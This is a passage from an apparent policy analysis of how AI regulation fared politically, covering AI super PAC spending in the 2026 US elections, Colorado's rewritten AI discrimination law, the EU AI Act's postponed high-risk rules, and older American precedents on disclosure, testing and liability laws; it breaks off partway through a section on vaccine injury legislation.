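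Leading the Future's campaign may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the group attacked him. Encode is an ally of Bores, so Calvin had a reason to describe the attack as a failure. The pro-Bores groups also spent more than twice as much as their opponents, which could explain much of his rise. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. With so much money on every side, nobody can tell what effect Leading the Future's spending had.

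### What a win rate measures

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost, and two were still awaiting theirs. Public First had won every race it entered except Bores's.

These records are weak evidence that the money changed results. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway. If a network supports 28 candidates who each have a 90 percent chance of winning without its help, it should expect about 25 wins even if its money has no effect. If its advertising raises each candidate's chance to 92 percent, it should expect about half a win more, which is too little to distinguish from luck.

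Super PACs look less successful when measured by dollars instead of seats. In White's *Election results*, which covers AI and crypto money together, they got what they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of the money went to the winning side. Groups spend little on races whose outcome is hardly in doubt and heavily on uncertain ones, so counting seats gives the most weight to the races that reveal least about their influence.

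The November results were worse for both networks, but their losses don't show that voters rejected their views on AI. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican, for a South Carolina Senate seat, and she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. By October Public First had spent $23.3 million across 14 races, more than half of it supporting Bores, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Public First*. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. In July Public First had announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress, so the party's bad year hurt it too.

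Voters often had no way of knowing what those views were. The Tech Oversight Project compiled a library of at least 175 advertisements, most of which do not discuss AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an advertisement from American Mission that presented a congressional candidate, Chris Gober, as a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The closest it came to mentioning AI was a line about investing in technology to defeat China. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups ran advertisements in Illinois about resisting Trump. The networks appear to have concluded that their own cause would not win votes.

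An advertisement that never mentions AI can still influence AI policy, because the candidate knows who paid for it. Kovacevich thinks the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning them not to regulate AI without consulting the industry, while Public First was promising to support those who did regulate it. If the warning worked, its main effect would be on bills that nobody introduced. Election results would not show those, or the legislators who quietly agreed to drop an audit. The warning from Bores's race was weaker than it could have been, because legislators considering a similar bill could see that the other side had spent $19 million defending him.

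The AI industry's political spending was modelled on Fairshake, a network of crypto super PACs that spent heavily in the 2024 elections. Congress then passed a law the crypto industry had wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. But most voters had no opinion about the rules crypto companies wanted, and no comparable network opposed them. AI companies faced a well-funded opponent within a few months, and voters already had opinions about AI.

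### Data centres and public opinion

Americans are wary of AI, but until recently few of them voted on it. In an NBC News poll of March 2026, 57 percent of voters said its risks outweighed its benefits. In polling reported by The Blaze, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and only about a tenth of each were more excited than concerned. Yet Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other.

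Culpepper would expect business to prefer a public that worries about AI but ranks it 29th among issues. Legislators can satisfy such voters with a modest law and give way to companies on the details, much as they did with California's chatbot audits. Voters who worry about AI in general also may not support a particular rule.

Data centres made AI a local issue. People who live near one may object to its water and electricity use, its noise or its effect on their power bills without understanding how a model works. In November voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" in South Carolina, which had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress.

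Industry donors changed their behaviour as the anger grew. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42 percent of it on the Bores race. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal filings that only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Sledge thinks the groups realised how unpopular AI had become. They may also have been saving money, but Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million that it could have spent on close races. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

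Public attention has therefore weakened the industry in elections, but it does not explain why preemption first failed. The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025, before either network existed and well before the votes on data centres. A better explanation is that state officials were organised against the moratorium and it offered no federal rules in return. Public anger seems to have mattered more in 2026, by helping to elect a Congress in which Trahan could drop the part of her bill that companies most wanted.

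It is less clear that anger over data centres will help other AI safety rules. A town that blocks a data centre avoids the noise and the demand on its water, whether or not AI models are tested for safety. Legislators could respond to these voters with rules on electricity prices and building permits, and leave the rules on audits and liability as they are. Companies may even find it easier to concede on frontier safety, where compliance has cost them little so far, than on data centres, which they need to train and run their models.

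## Colorado and the European Union: rules weakened after they passed

Opponents of a rule can keep working against it after it becomes law. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, is still in force, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the part that affects the most organisations. The duties on developers of large models started on time.

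### What Colorado asked of businesses

Algorithmic discrimination happens when software treats people worse because of their race, sex, age or disability, whether or not anyone intended it. A hiring program trained on a company's past hiring decisions might learn to rate women lower. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, schooling or health care.

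The developer of such a system and the deployer, meaning the business that used it, would both have had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out how each could show that it had done so. A developer would have had to document the system for its customers and tell the attorney general about any discrimination it discovered. A deployer would have had to run a risk-management programme, write an impact assessment and review the system every year. It would also have had to tell people that it was using AI, let them correct wrong data and, where feasible, appeal to a human. A hospital that bought one program to rank job applicants would have had to meet all the deployer's requirements for that program.

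Legislators passed the bill in four weeks, by 41 votes to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 17 May 2024 "with reservations", in a message quoted by DLA Piper (2024). He objected that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent and created complex duties with few exceptions for small businesses. But he told reporters there was enough time to improve the law before it was due to take effect in February 2026, according to The Colorado Sun (2024).

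The late start allowed Polis to sign a law he disliked. It also gave opponents almost two years when businesses could estimate the law's costs but nobody had yet benefited from it. Within a month, Polis, the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised in a public letter to revise it. The letter (State of Colorado, 2024) proposed a narrower definition of AI, fewer duties for small companies that only use software made by others, and investigations after the fact instead of mandatory disclosure.

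### Why so many groups opposed it

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had asked Polis to veto the bill. A week after he signed it, 16 organisations sent him the American Financial Services Association's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). Technology groups such as TechNet signed it, but so did associations of hospitals, card issuers, payment companies and advertisers. The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora later asked legislators to pause the law, citing lost jobs and millions of dollars in expenses, according to Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025). The governor's office said that school districts and universities also wanted a delay.

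This fits poorly with Wilson's scheme. The law spread its costs over thousands of employers, lenders and hospitals, and people who each bear a small part of a cost are not expected to organise against it. California's SB 53 placed its main duties on a few developers, yet it met less resistance.

Olson's theory of selective incentives resolves much of the difficulty. Suppose the Colorado law cost each business $50,000. No single business would pay for a $1 million campaign to save $50,000. But an association with 1,000 such members has $50 million at stake, so the campaign is worthwhile if it raises the chance of avoiding those costs by more than two percentage points. The association already employs lobbyists, and it doesn't have to recruit anyone because its members already pay dues for insurance, training and contacts. Thousands of businesses can therefore organise against a cost much more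 easily than millions of job applicants can organise to defend a benefit.

Employers and hospitals also have advantages that AI developers lack. Nearly every legislator's district has some, while the largest AI companies are concentrated in a few cities outside Colorado. A hospital or school that complains about paperwork gets more sympathy than Google does. Many of SB 1047's opponents had no duties under that bill and had to argue that it would harm them indirectly, but a Colorado employer could point to the impact assessment it would have to write.

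The people the law would have protected were in a weaker position. People usually never learn why a program rejected them for a job. Consumer groups, unions and civil rights organisations spoke for them, and some of these groups thought the law too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Colorado Sun that the law originated in model legislation written by Workday, which sells human-resources software. Workday said it had talked to legislators in Connecticut and elsewhere but not in Colorado. It welcomed the law as a step towards a common approach among states, so the technology industry was not united against it.

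### Two failed deals

Once a law has passed, its defenders can protect it by blocking bills that would change it, and in Colorado they did so twice. In spring 2025, Rodriguez introduced a bill to soften the law, but The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that legislators shelved it after the technology industry and consumer advocates could not agree on the changes. The Colorado Technology Association had testified against the bill, even though it was meant to address the industry's complaints. Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor of the original law, then stopped a late attempt to postpone it.

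Polis put the subject on the agenda of a special session that August. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's new bill, according to an Axios Denver analysis cited in *Colorado's AI Act* (Simon, 2025). On the Sunday night of the session, the leading Democrats thought they had a deal, but it collapsed the next morning, mainly over a clause that would have made developers and deployers jointly liable for discrimination.

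Under joint liability, a victim can collect the full damages from any of the companies responsible. If a court awarded $1 million against an employer that was 80 percent to blame and a developer that was 20 percent to blame, the developer might have to pay all of it, rather than the $200,000 it would owe if damages were divided by fault. Rodriguez said that businesses, consumer advocates, unions and educators had come together and that "big tech" had refused because of the liability. Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) reported that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce also called the clause "harmful", so the objections did not come only from big tech. Still, moving costs from many employers to a few developers seems to have reduced employers' opposition and hardened developers' opposition, as Wilson would have expected.

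Without a deal, legislators only moved the law's starting date to 30 June 2026. The delay mattered more than it seemed to, because it gave opponents time to try again before the law took effect. Simon reasonably saw it at the time as a sign of the law's resilience, since 150 lobbyists had won only a few months and changed none of the law's duties.

### The 2026 rewrite

In October 2025 Polis convened a working group of consumer groups, hospitals, schools, small businesses, technology companies and investors. The following March the group unanimously proposed a replacement, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026). Rodriguez introduced a bill based largely on that proposal on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The table draws mainly on the official summaries of the two laws, the second being the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated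 Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for developers and deployers | None beyond existing discrimination law |
| Work inside the deployer's business | Risk programme, impact assessments, yearly reviews | Keep records for three years |
| Developer's documentation for customers | Yes | Yes |
| What the person affected is told | That AI is part of the decision, with an explanation for anyone who objects to the result | That AI is in use, with a plain account of its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision |
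| Correction of data and human review | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $20,000 per violation | Attorney general, who until 2030 must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation first |
| Start | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 2027 |

The new law removed obligations including the general duty of care, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). It kept most of the provisions a rejected applicant would notice. California's legislators had made similar choices in the chatbot law SB 1119. Colorado's new law also sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases, but it doesn't create a new right to sue.

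Not all of this was a defeat for the public. The American Civil Liberties Union's Colorado branch, a disability coalition and the main teachers' union supported the rewrite at its first hearing, alongside the hospital and technology associations. The Chamber of Commerce, two labour groups and Consumer Reports wanted amendments, and no witness listed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) asked legislators to reject it. The public may also benefit more from a right to human review that takes effect than from a duty of care that never does. But opponents of the 2024 law clearly saw the rewrite as a victory. Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* (2026) counted it among the business lobby's largest successes of the year, and Rodriguez told CBS News that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead" of his time.

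Federal pressure probably made the rewrite easier to pass, but the campaign inside Colorado better explains the new law's content. Polis convened the working group two months before President Trump's order against state AI laws, and the group made its proposal three weeks before Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department (2026) joined the suit two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies guard against unintended differences between groups. The state's attorney general agreed to a pause, and a magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

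Other states were also abandoning broad rules on algorithmic discrimination. Babwah Brennen described 2026 as a year of "near total collapse" for such rules, although states kept passing narrower ones, such as limits on health insurers' use of AI.

### Two sets of duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which apply to developers such as OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral. It also has rules for high-risk systems, which cover AI used for purposes such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, judging creditworthiness or guiding a surgical robot. Like Colorado's 2024 law, the high-risk rules burden both the companies that make such systems and the many organisations that use them.

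| | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for the most capable models, also testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Risk management, checks on data, record-keeping, human oversight and an assessment before sale |
| Practical guide | Code of practice, published July 2025 | Technical standards, mostly unfinished |
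| Original start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

The Act presumes that a model belongs to the most capable group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The largest version of Llama 3.1 is well above the European threshold but well below California's. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in revenue could owe €600 million, several hundred times the largest single fine in California, New York or Illinois.

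Developers nevertheless mostly accepted these duties once they were law. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies and campaigners, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Its lawsuit in Colorado also concerned discrimination rather than safety, and Musk had supported the safety bill SB 1047.

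Signing the voluntary code added little burden because companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Meta, which did not sign, must still show in some other way that it complies. Signatories get a set of steps that the Commission regards as a practical way to comply, although the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Much of the safety chapter also described work that the leading developers were already doing.

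### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, published an open letter asking the EU to postpone both sets of duties for two years. The Commission refused, and the rules for general-purpose AI began to apply on 2 August. In October the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, and in November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of a deregulation package called the Digital Omnibus.

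The European Parliament approved the AI part of the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) shows that national governments adopted it on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have started. Those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery.

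The official reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The standards bodies missed the Commission's first deadline of April 2025 and its second of August 2025, and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Without standards, a small maker of hiring software would have had to guess what counted as adequate human oversight and risk a fine if it guessed wrong.

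The lack of official standards was a real problem, but it cannot fully explain the delay. General-purpose models had no official standards either, and the Commission had not asked for any. The code that took their place appeared only three weeks before the duties began, yet the Commission kept to its date. The two sets of rules differed in who had to comply. A few well-staffed developers could read a new code in three weeks, but the high-risk rules applied to companies in every member state. They also applied to public bodies, so the governments that voted for the delay would have had to comply with some of the rules themselves.

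Parliament and governments also added an easy rule to the Omnibus, alongside the delay to a difficult one. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. The ban followed a scandal over such images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

Some critics wanted the EU to retreat further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. The point about time is broadly right as the law stands, because the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties and did not repeal them. That is a much smaller change than Colorado's.

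### What companies had asked for

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analysed what companies, campaign groups, universities and others told the Commission in public consultations while the EU was preparing the Act. All types of respondent, including businesses, expressed some concern about AI and supported some form of regulation. Businesses were less worried than the others and wanted looser rules, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

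The last result supports Callander's argument that a young industry becomes harder to regulate as it grows. The first result is easy to overrate, because a company loses nothing by telling a public consultation that it favours some form of regulation. The consultations also took place before ChatGPT appeared, when few respondents had general-purpose models in mind. Opposition to rules for those models came later, and partly from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of the underlying models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The proposal failed, but the final Act left much of the detail to a code.

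### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed American reforms for years after Congress passed them. He found that a reform's survival depends less on how it passed than on what people do afterwards. A reform lasts if companies and other groups make investments that would lose their value if it were undone, or if it breaks up the alliances that supported the old system.

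Airline deregulation is one of his clearest cases. After Congress ended federal control of fares and routes in 1978, airlines bought aircraft and built hub airports to suit open competition, and new carriers entered the market. Congress also abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, so no agency remained to run the old system. The 1986 tax reform was more fragile because closing loopholes didn't lead anyone to build a factory or business that depended on their staying closed, and the groups that had lost their tax breaks kept lobbying. Within a few years Congress was raising rates and adding new breaks.

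Colorado's 2024 law had almost no chance to create such investments. No applicant used it to appeal a decision, and no consultancy could count on a steady income from impact assessments. Companies that prepared early for the February 2026 deadline spent money that others saved by waiting, and each delay made waiting look wiser. The old alliance of business associations stayed intact. Biden's reporting rule for large training runs also ended before anyone had come to depend on it.

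In Europe, developers have hired compliance staff and written the documents that the code for general-purpose AI requires. A company that has paid for this has some reason to want its competitors to pay too. The Commission also has an AI Office to supervise compliance. Repeal is still possible, and a developer might prefer to save next year's costs, but it would now save the leading companies less than it would have in 2024.

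The high-risk rules are more vulnerable. Without standards, companies could not be sure what to invest in, and the delay has penalised those that invested anyway. Testing bodies and compliance consultants would gain from a firm date, but most of their customers have yet to arrive. However, the new deadlines are fixed in law, and the first standard gives companies something to build on. If the remaining standards arrive in 2027 and companies start paying for assessments, the December deadline will have some defenders. If the standards are late again, the companies that asked for the first delay can use the same argument to ask for another.

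Patashnik's account is harder to use for forecasting than for explanation. Companies decide whether to spend money on a rule partly by whether they expect it to last, so their spending may reflect the rule's strength as much as cause it. Still, the account suggests watching the gap between when a law passes and when its requirements begin. Illinois passed its audit requirement almost unanimously, but the audits do not begin until 2028, and few auditors will earn anything from them before then.

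## Reporting, testing and liability rules in other industries

AI safety laws are too new to show which kinds last. American rules on reporting, testing and liability in other industries are much older, and some have been in force for more than 80 years. The eleven measures compared here include two that never became law and one that the government later reduced to almost nothing, because a list of only successes would make any way of passing a rule look effective.

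### Two disclosure laws

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public database of the toxic chemicals that American factories release or send away as waste. It exists largely because gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984 and killed more than 2,500 people. The next year, a leak from one of the company's plants in West Virginia sent more than 150 people for medical treatment. Congress was already rewriting the Superfund law on contaminated land, so supporters of disclosure could attach their proposal to that bill. The House accepted a reporting amendment by 212 votes to 211 in December 1985, according to LCV's *Superfund*, an environmental group's record of the vote. The inventory became law the following October.

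*Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know* (Wolf, 1996) recounts how industry and the Reagan administration's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both fought the disclosure rules. The EPA estimated that the whole law, which also covered emergency planning, would cost an average business only $400 to $10,000 a year. Companies were more afraid of what people would do with the information. One corporate lawyer predicted "panic in the streets", and another called the law a "veritable gold mine" for people who wanted to sue. The cost of a reporting rule therefore depends partly on who sees the reports. For AI developers, publishing the reports that the state frontier laws require could eventually cost more than writing them.

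Congress exempted factories with fewer than ten full-time workers and those that handled only small amounts of the listed chemicals. The rest could estimate their releases instead of measuring them. They could also ask to keep a chemical's exact identity secret as a trade secret, but only 28 of the more than 19,000 facilities that filed reports in the first year did so. Companies also wanted the federal law to override state laws, for the same reason that AI developers do, but Congress refused.

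The inventory has grown since then. Congress added recycling and waste reduction to the reports in 1990, and in 1994 the list of chemicals nearly doubled to more than 600. In 1992 the Small Business Administration asked the EPA to exempt small emitters, arguing that this would remove 90 percent of the reports and still capture at least 85 percent of the releases. The EPA showed little enthusiasm. Even the second Trump administration, which has cut many environmental rules, added a chemical in February 2026 (EPA, 2026). Environmental groups had expected little from the inventory, but Wolf found that it was very useful to them, and journalists and regulators used it too. These users became its defenders, which is consistent with Patashnik's account of lasting reforms.

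The Corporate Transparency Act took much longer to pass and lasted for much less time. It required companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned them, so that criminals could not hide behind shell companies. Senators introduced the first version in May 2008, after an international body criticised the United States for not collecting this information. Business Law Today's *The Corporate Transparency Act* (2021) lists four more proposals that failed before a 2019 bill became the basis of the law.

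The sponsors broke the deadlock without a disaster to prompt action, by changing who would have to do the work, as Roll Call's *After 12 years of work, Congress is set to disclose hidden corporate* (2020) describes. Early bills required the states to collect the information, and the national association of secretaries of state opposed them. The secretaries supported a later version that gave the job to FinCEN. In 2016 the Treasury had ordered banks to identify the owners of their corporate customers, and banks came to see advantages in making companies report for themselves. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had warned that the proposal would burden millions of legitimate businesses with red tape, endorsed legislation in June 2020. The sponsors attached the bill to the annual defence bill, which passed by 335 to 78 in the House and 84 to 13 in the Senate, according to Flook's *‘Long Overdue’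 Anonymous Shell Company Reforms Move Forward*. Congress then overrode President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021.

Much of the business support came from companies that would not have to file. The Act exempted banks, insurers and utilities, along with any company that had an American office, more than 20 full-time employees and more than $5 million in revenue. The duty to file fell on tens of millions of small companies, whereas AI laws usually exempt small companies and cover large ones. The National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small companies, was the largest trade group still opposed in 2019.

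Reporting under the Corporate Transparency Act began in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury said it would stop enforcing the Act against American companies, and Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that a rule of August 2026 made their exemption permanent. Wiley Rein's *FinCEN Guts Corporate Transparency Act* cites FinCEN estimates that the change cut the number of companies that had to report from about 32 million to just under 12,000. FinCEN is also deleting the information that Americans had already submitted.

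The ownership rule had a statute behind it, unlike Biden's rule on large training runs, but it hardly did better. Federal district courts had ruled against the Act and for a time blocked reporting nationwide. But the requirements were back in force on 18 February 2025, 12 days before the Treasury stopped enforcing them against American companies, and that December an appeals court reversed one of the rulings, as Morrison Foerster recounts. The decisive weakness was the last item in the Act's long list of exemptions, which allowed the Treasury, with the agreement of two other departments, to exempt any class of company whose reports would not serve the public interest. The proposed FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, because the Commerce Department could raise its thresholds by regulation. A later administration that disliked the law could try to raise them until they covered hardly any developers.

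The ownership database was also confidential, so journalists and campaigners had not come to depend on it. Police and prosecutors could use it, but it had been running for little more than a year.

### Cybersecurity in 2012 and 2022

The Cybersecurity Act of 2012, a bill in Congress, would originally have required operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and pipelines, to meet security standards. The Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The bill's main sponsors, Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins, then made the standards voluntary. A floor statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee counts this change among "major and difficult concessions".

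The Chamber still opposed the bill, and Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, complained about this in a speech (Congressional Record, 2012). Reid had a political reason to blame a business lobby for Republican votes, but The Hill also reported that the Chamber had "lobbied fiercely" (*Senate votes down Lieberman, Collins Cybersecurity Act a second time*). The Senate needed 60 votes to end debate. The August vote was 52 to 46, mostly along party lines (ZwillGen, *Cybersecurity Legislation Fails in the Senate*, 2012), and a second attempt in November failed 51 to 47. In February 2013 President Obama signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for the same industries. Scott Wiener had similar trouble winning support for SB 1047, when amendments persuaded Anthropic and almost nobody else.

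The sponsors of the 2012 bill were warning about an attack that had not yet happened. By 2021, hackers working for Russian intelligence had entered government networks through software made by SolarWinds, and a ransomware attack had shut down the Colonial Pipeline, causing petrol shortages along the East Coast. In July 2021 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to require companies to report such incidents. He said in the Congressional Record's *Cyber Incident Notification Act* (2021) that his cosponsor, Collins, had been "way ahead of the curve" in 2012.

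This time business groups negotiated, and that October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) and more than 30 other associations sent Congress their terms. They asked for at least 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 24 in Warner's bill, and wanted to report only confirmed incidents. They also wanted protection from lawsuits based on the reports, no fines, and a full public consultation before any rule took effect. Government officials disagreed about penalties. The head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, testified in favour of fines, arguing that subpoenas were too slow, according to The Hill's *Senators roll out bill giving organizations 24 hours to report ransomware attack*.

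The March 2022 law gave the associations most of what they had asked for. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and CISA can subpoena a company that fails to report but cannot fine it. The law protects the reports from use in lawsuits. The associations' main loss was that the 72 hours run from when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened, not from when it confirms one. Companies will also have to report ransom payments within 24 hours.

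The consultation may prove to be the most valuable concession. CISA proposed a rule in 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline and then asked for more comments (*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. The rule reached the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, more than four and a half years after the law passed (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, private companies do not have to report anything under the law.

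The attacks clearly helped the 2022 law pass, but the law also imposed a much lighter duty than the 2012 bill had proposed. Reporting a break-in costs less than securing a power grid against one. Because both factors changed between the two bills, it is impossible to tell from them alone which mattered more.

### Drugs and chemicals

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new drug without testing it. In 1933 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to tighten the law, and makers of patent medicines fought it with support from newspapers that carried their advertisements. By 1937 much of the industry had accepted a weaker version, but the bill then stalled in a dispute over which agency should police advertising.

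That autumn a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for infections, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Selling an untested poison as medicine was not illegal. The government could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress then added a rule requiring makers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and President Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938. The rule was fairly mild, because a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Congress gave supervision of most drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, as many manufacturers had wanted.

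The second big change began as a campaign about drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug companies in 1959, and in 1961 he introduced a bill to limit their patents and require proof that drugs work. By the summer of 1962, the industry had helped to weaken the bill badly. Then the *Washington Post* reported on thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of safety.

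Within three months of the thalidomide scandal, both houses unanimously passed a law that required companies to prove a drug's effectiveness and get FDA approval before selling it. Drug companies stopped fighting the testing rules, and Kefauver gave up the limits on patents. The scandal led Congress to pass a bill it was already considering, although the best-known requirement, proof of effectiveness, had little to do with thalidomide. The drug was an effective sedative but unsafe, and Kelsey had already blocked it under the existing law.

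Both laws remain the basis of American drug regulation. The release ban in SB 1047 would have imposed something like the 1962 system on AI developers in a single step, although no deaths had prompted it and AI had no accepted equivalent of a clinical trial.

The Toxic Substances Control Act, a US law on chemical testing, did very little once it passed. The Nixon administration proposed an early version in 1971, and chemical companies resisted it for five years. Congress passed the act in 1976 after a series of contamination scandals. In one, workers at a pesticide plant in Hopewell, Virginia, had developed tremors from a chemical called kepone, which had also polluted the James River.

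Manufacturers of new chemicals had to notify the EPA 90 days in advance, but they did not have to run safety tests first. The EPA usually needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order tests, and without tests it often had none. The roughly 60,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market. To restrict one, the agency had to choose the least burdensome measure that would control the risk. In 1991 a court applied that standard and overturned most of the agency's asbestos ban, and the agency made little attempt to ban existing chemicals for decades afterwards.

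Senator Frank Lautenberg introduced a bill to strengthen the Act in 2005. It became law in 2016, after his death, with support from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association. By then states were restricting individual chemicals, and some retailers were refusing to stock products that contained them. The new law required the EPA to review chemicals already on the market and no longer made it choose the least burdensome measure. In return, the EPA's decisions would override many future state restrictions, though older state rules stayed in force. The House approved the bill 403 to 12.

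This is the closest precedent for the exchange in the FRONTIER Act, where developers would accept federal duties in return for relief from state laws. It suggests such a deal is possible even after years of failure. But chemical companies also faced shoppers who no longer trusted a federal law known to be weak, a problem AI developers mostly lack. The deal also divided environmental groups, some of which thought it took too much power from the states.

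### Three attempts to limit lawsuits

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with liability for possible future nuclear accidents. Congress had allowed private companies to own reactors in 1954, but insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and reactor suppliers such as Westinghouse said they could not risk a larger loss. A government study published in 1957 estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion in property damage.

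The Act required operators to buy the available insurance and promised up to $500 million more from the government. It capped total liability for an accident at the sum of the two, $560 million. In the study's worst case, victims would have received about eight cents for each dollar of property damage, even if none of the money went to compensation for deaths or injuries. Congress later moved most of the burden from taxpayers to the industry. If the damage from an accident exceeds one operator's insurance, every operator has to contribute, and together they can now provide roughly $16 billion. In 2024 Congress renewed the Act until 2065.

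Price-Anderson limited what victims could recover, but it also made sure that money would be available to pay them. The liability shield for AI in Illinois's SB 3444 would have blocked claims without providing any compensation. Requiring AI developers to carry insurance, as Charlie Bullock has suggested, would be closer to the nuclear model.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 made a similar exchange. In 1982 a television documentary claimed that the whooping cough vaccine was damaging children's brains. Parents formed a national group, and many sued. Later research did not support most of the claims about brain damage. Manufacturers raised prices or stopped production, and in late 1984 officials advised doctors to postpone some booster doses because supplies were short.

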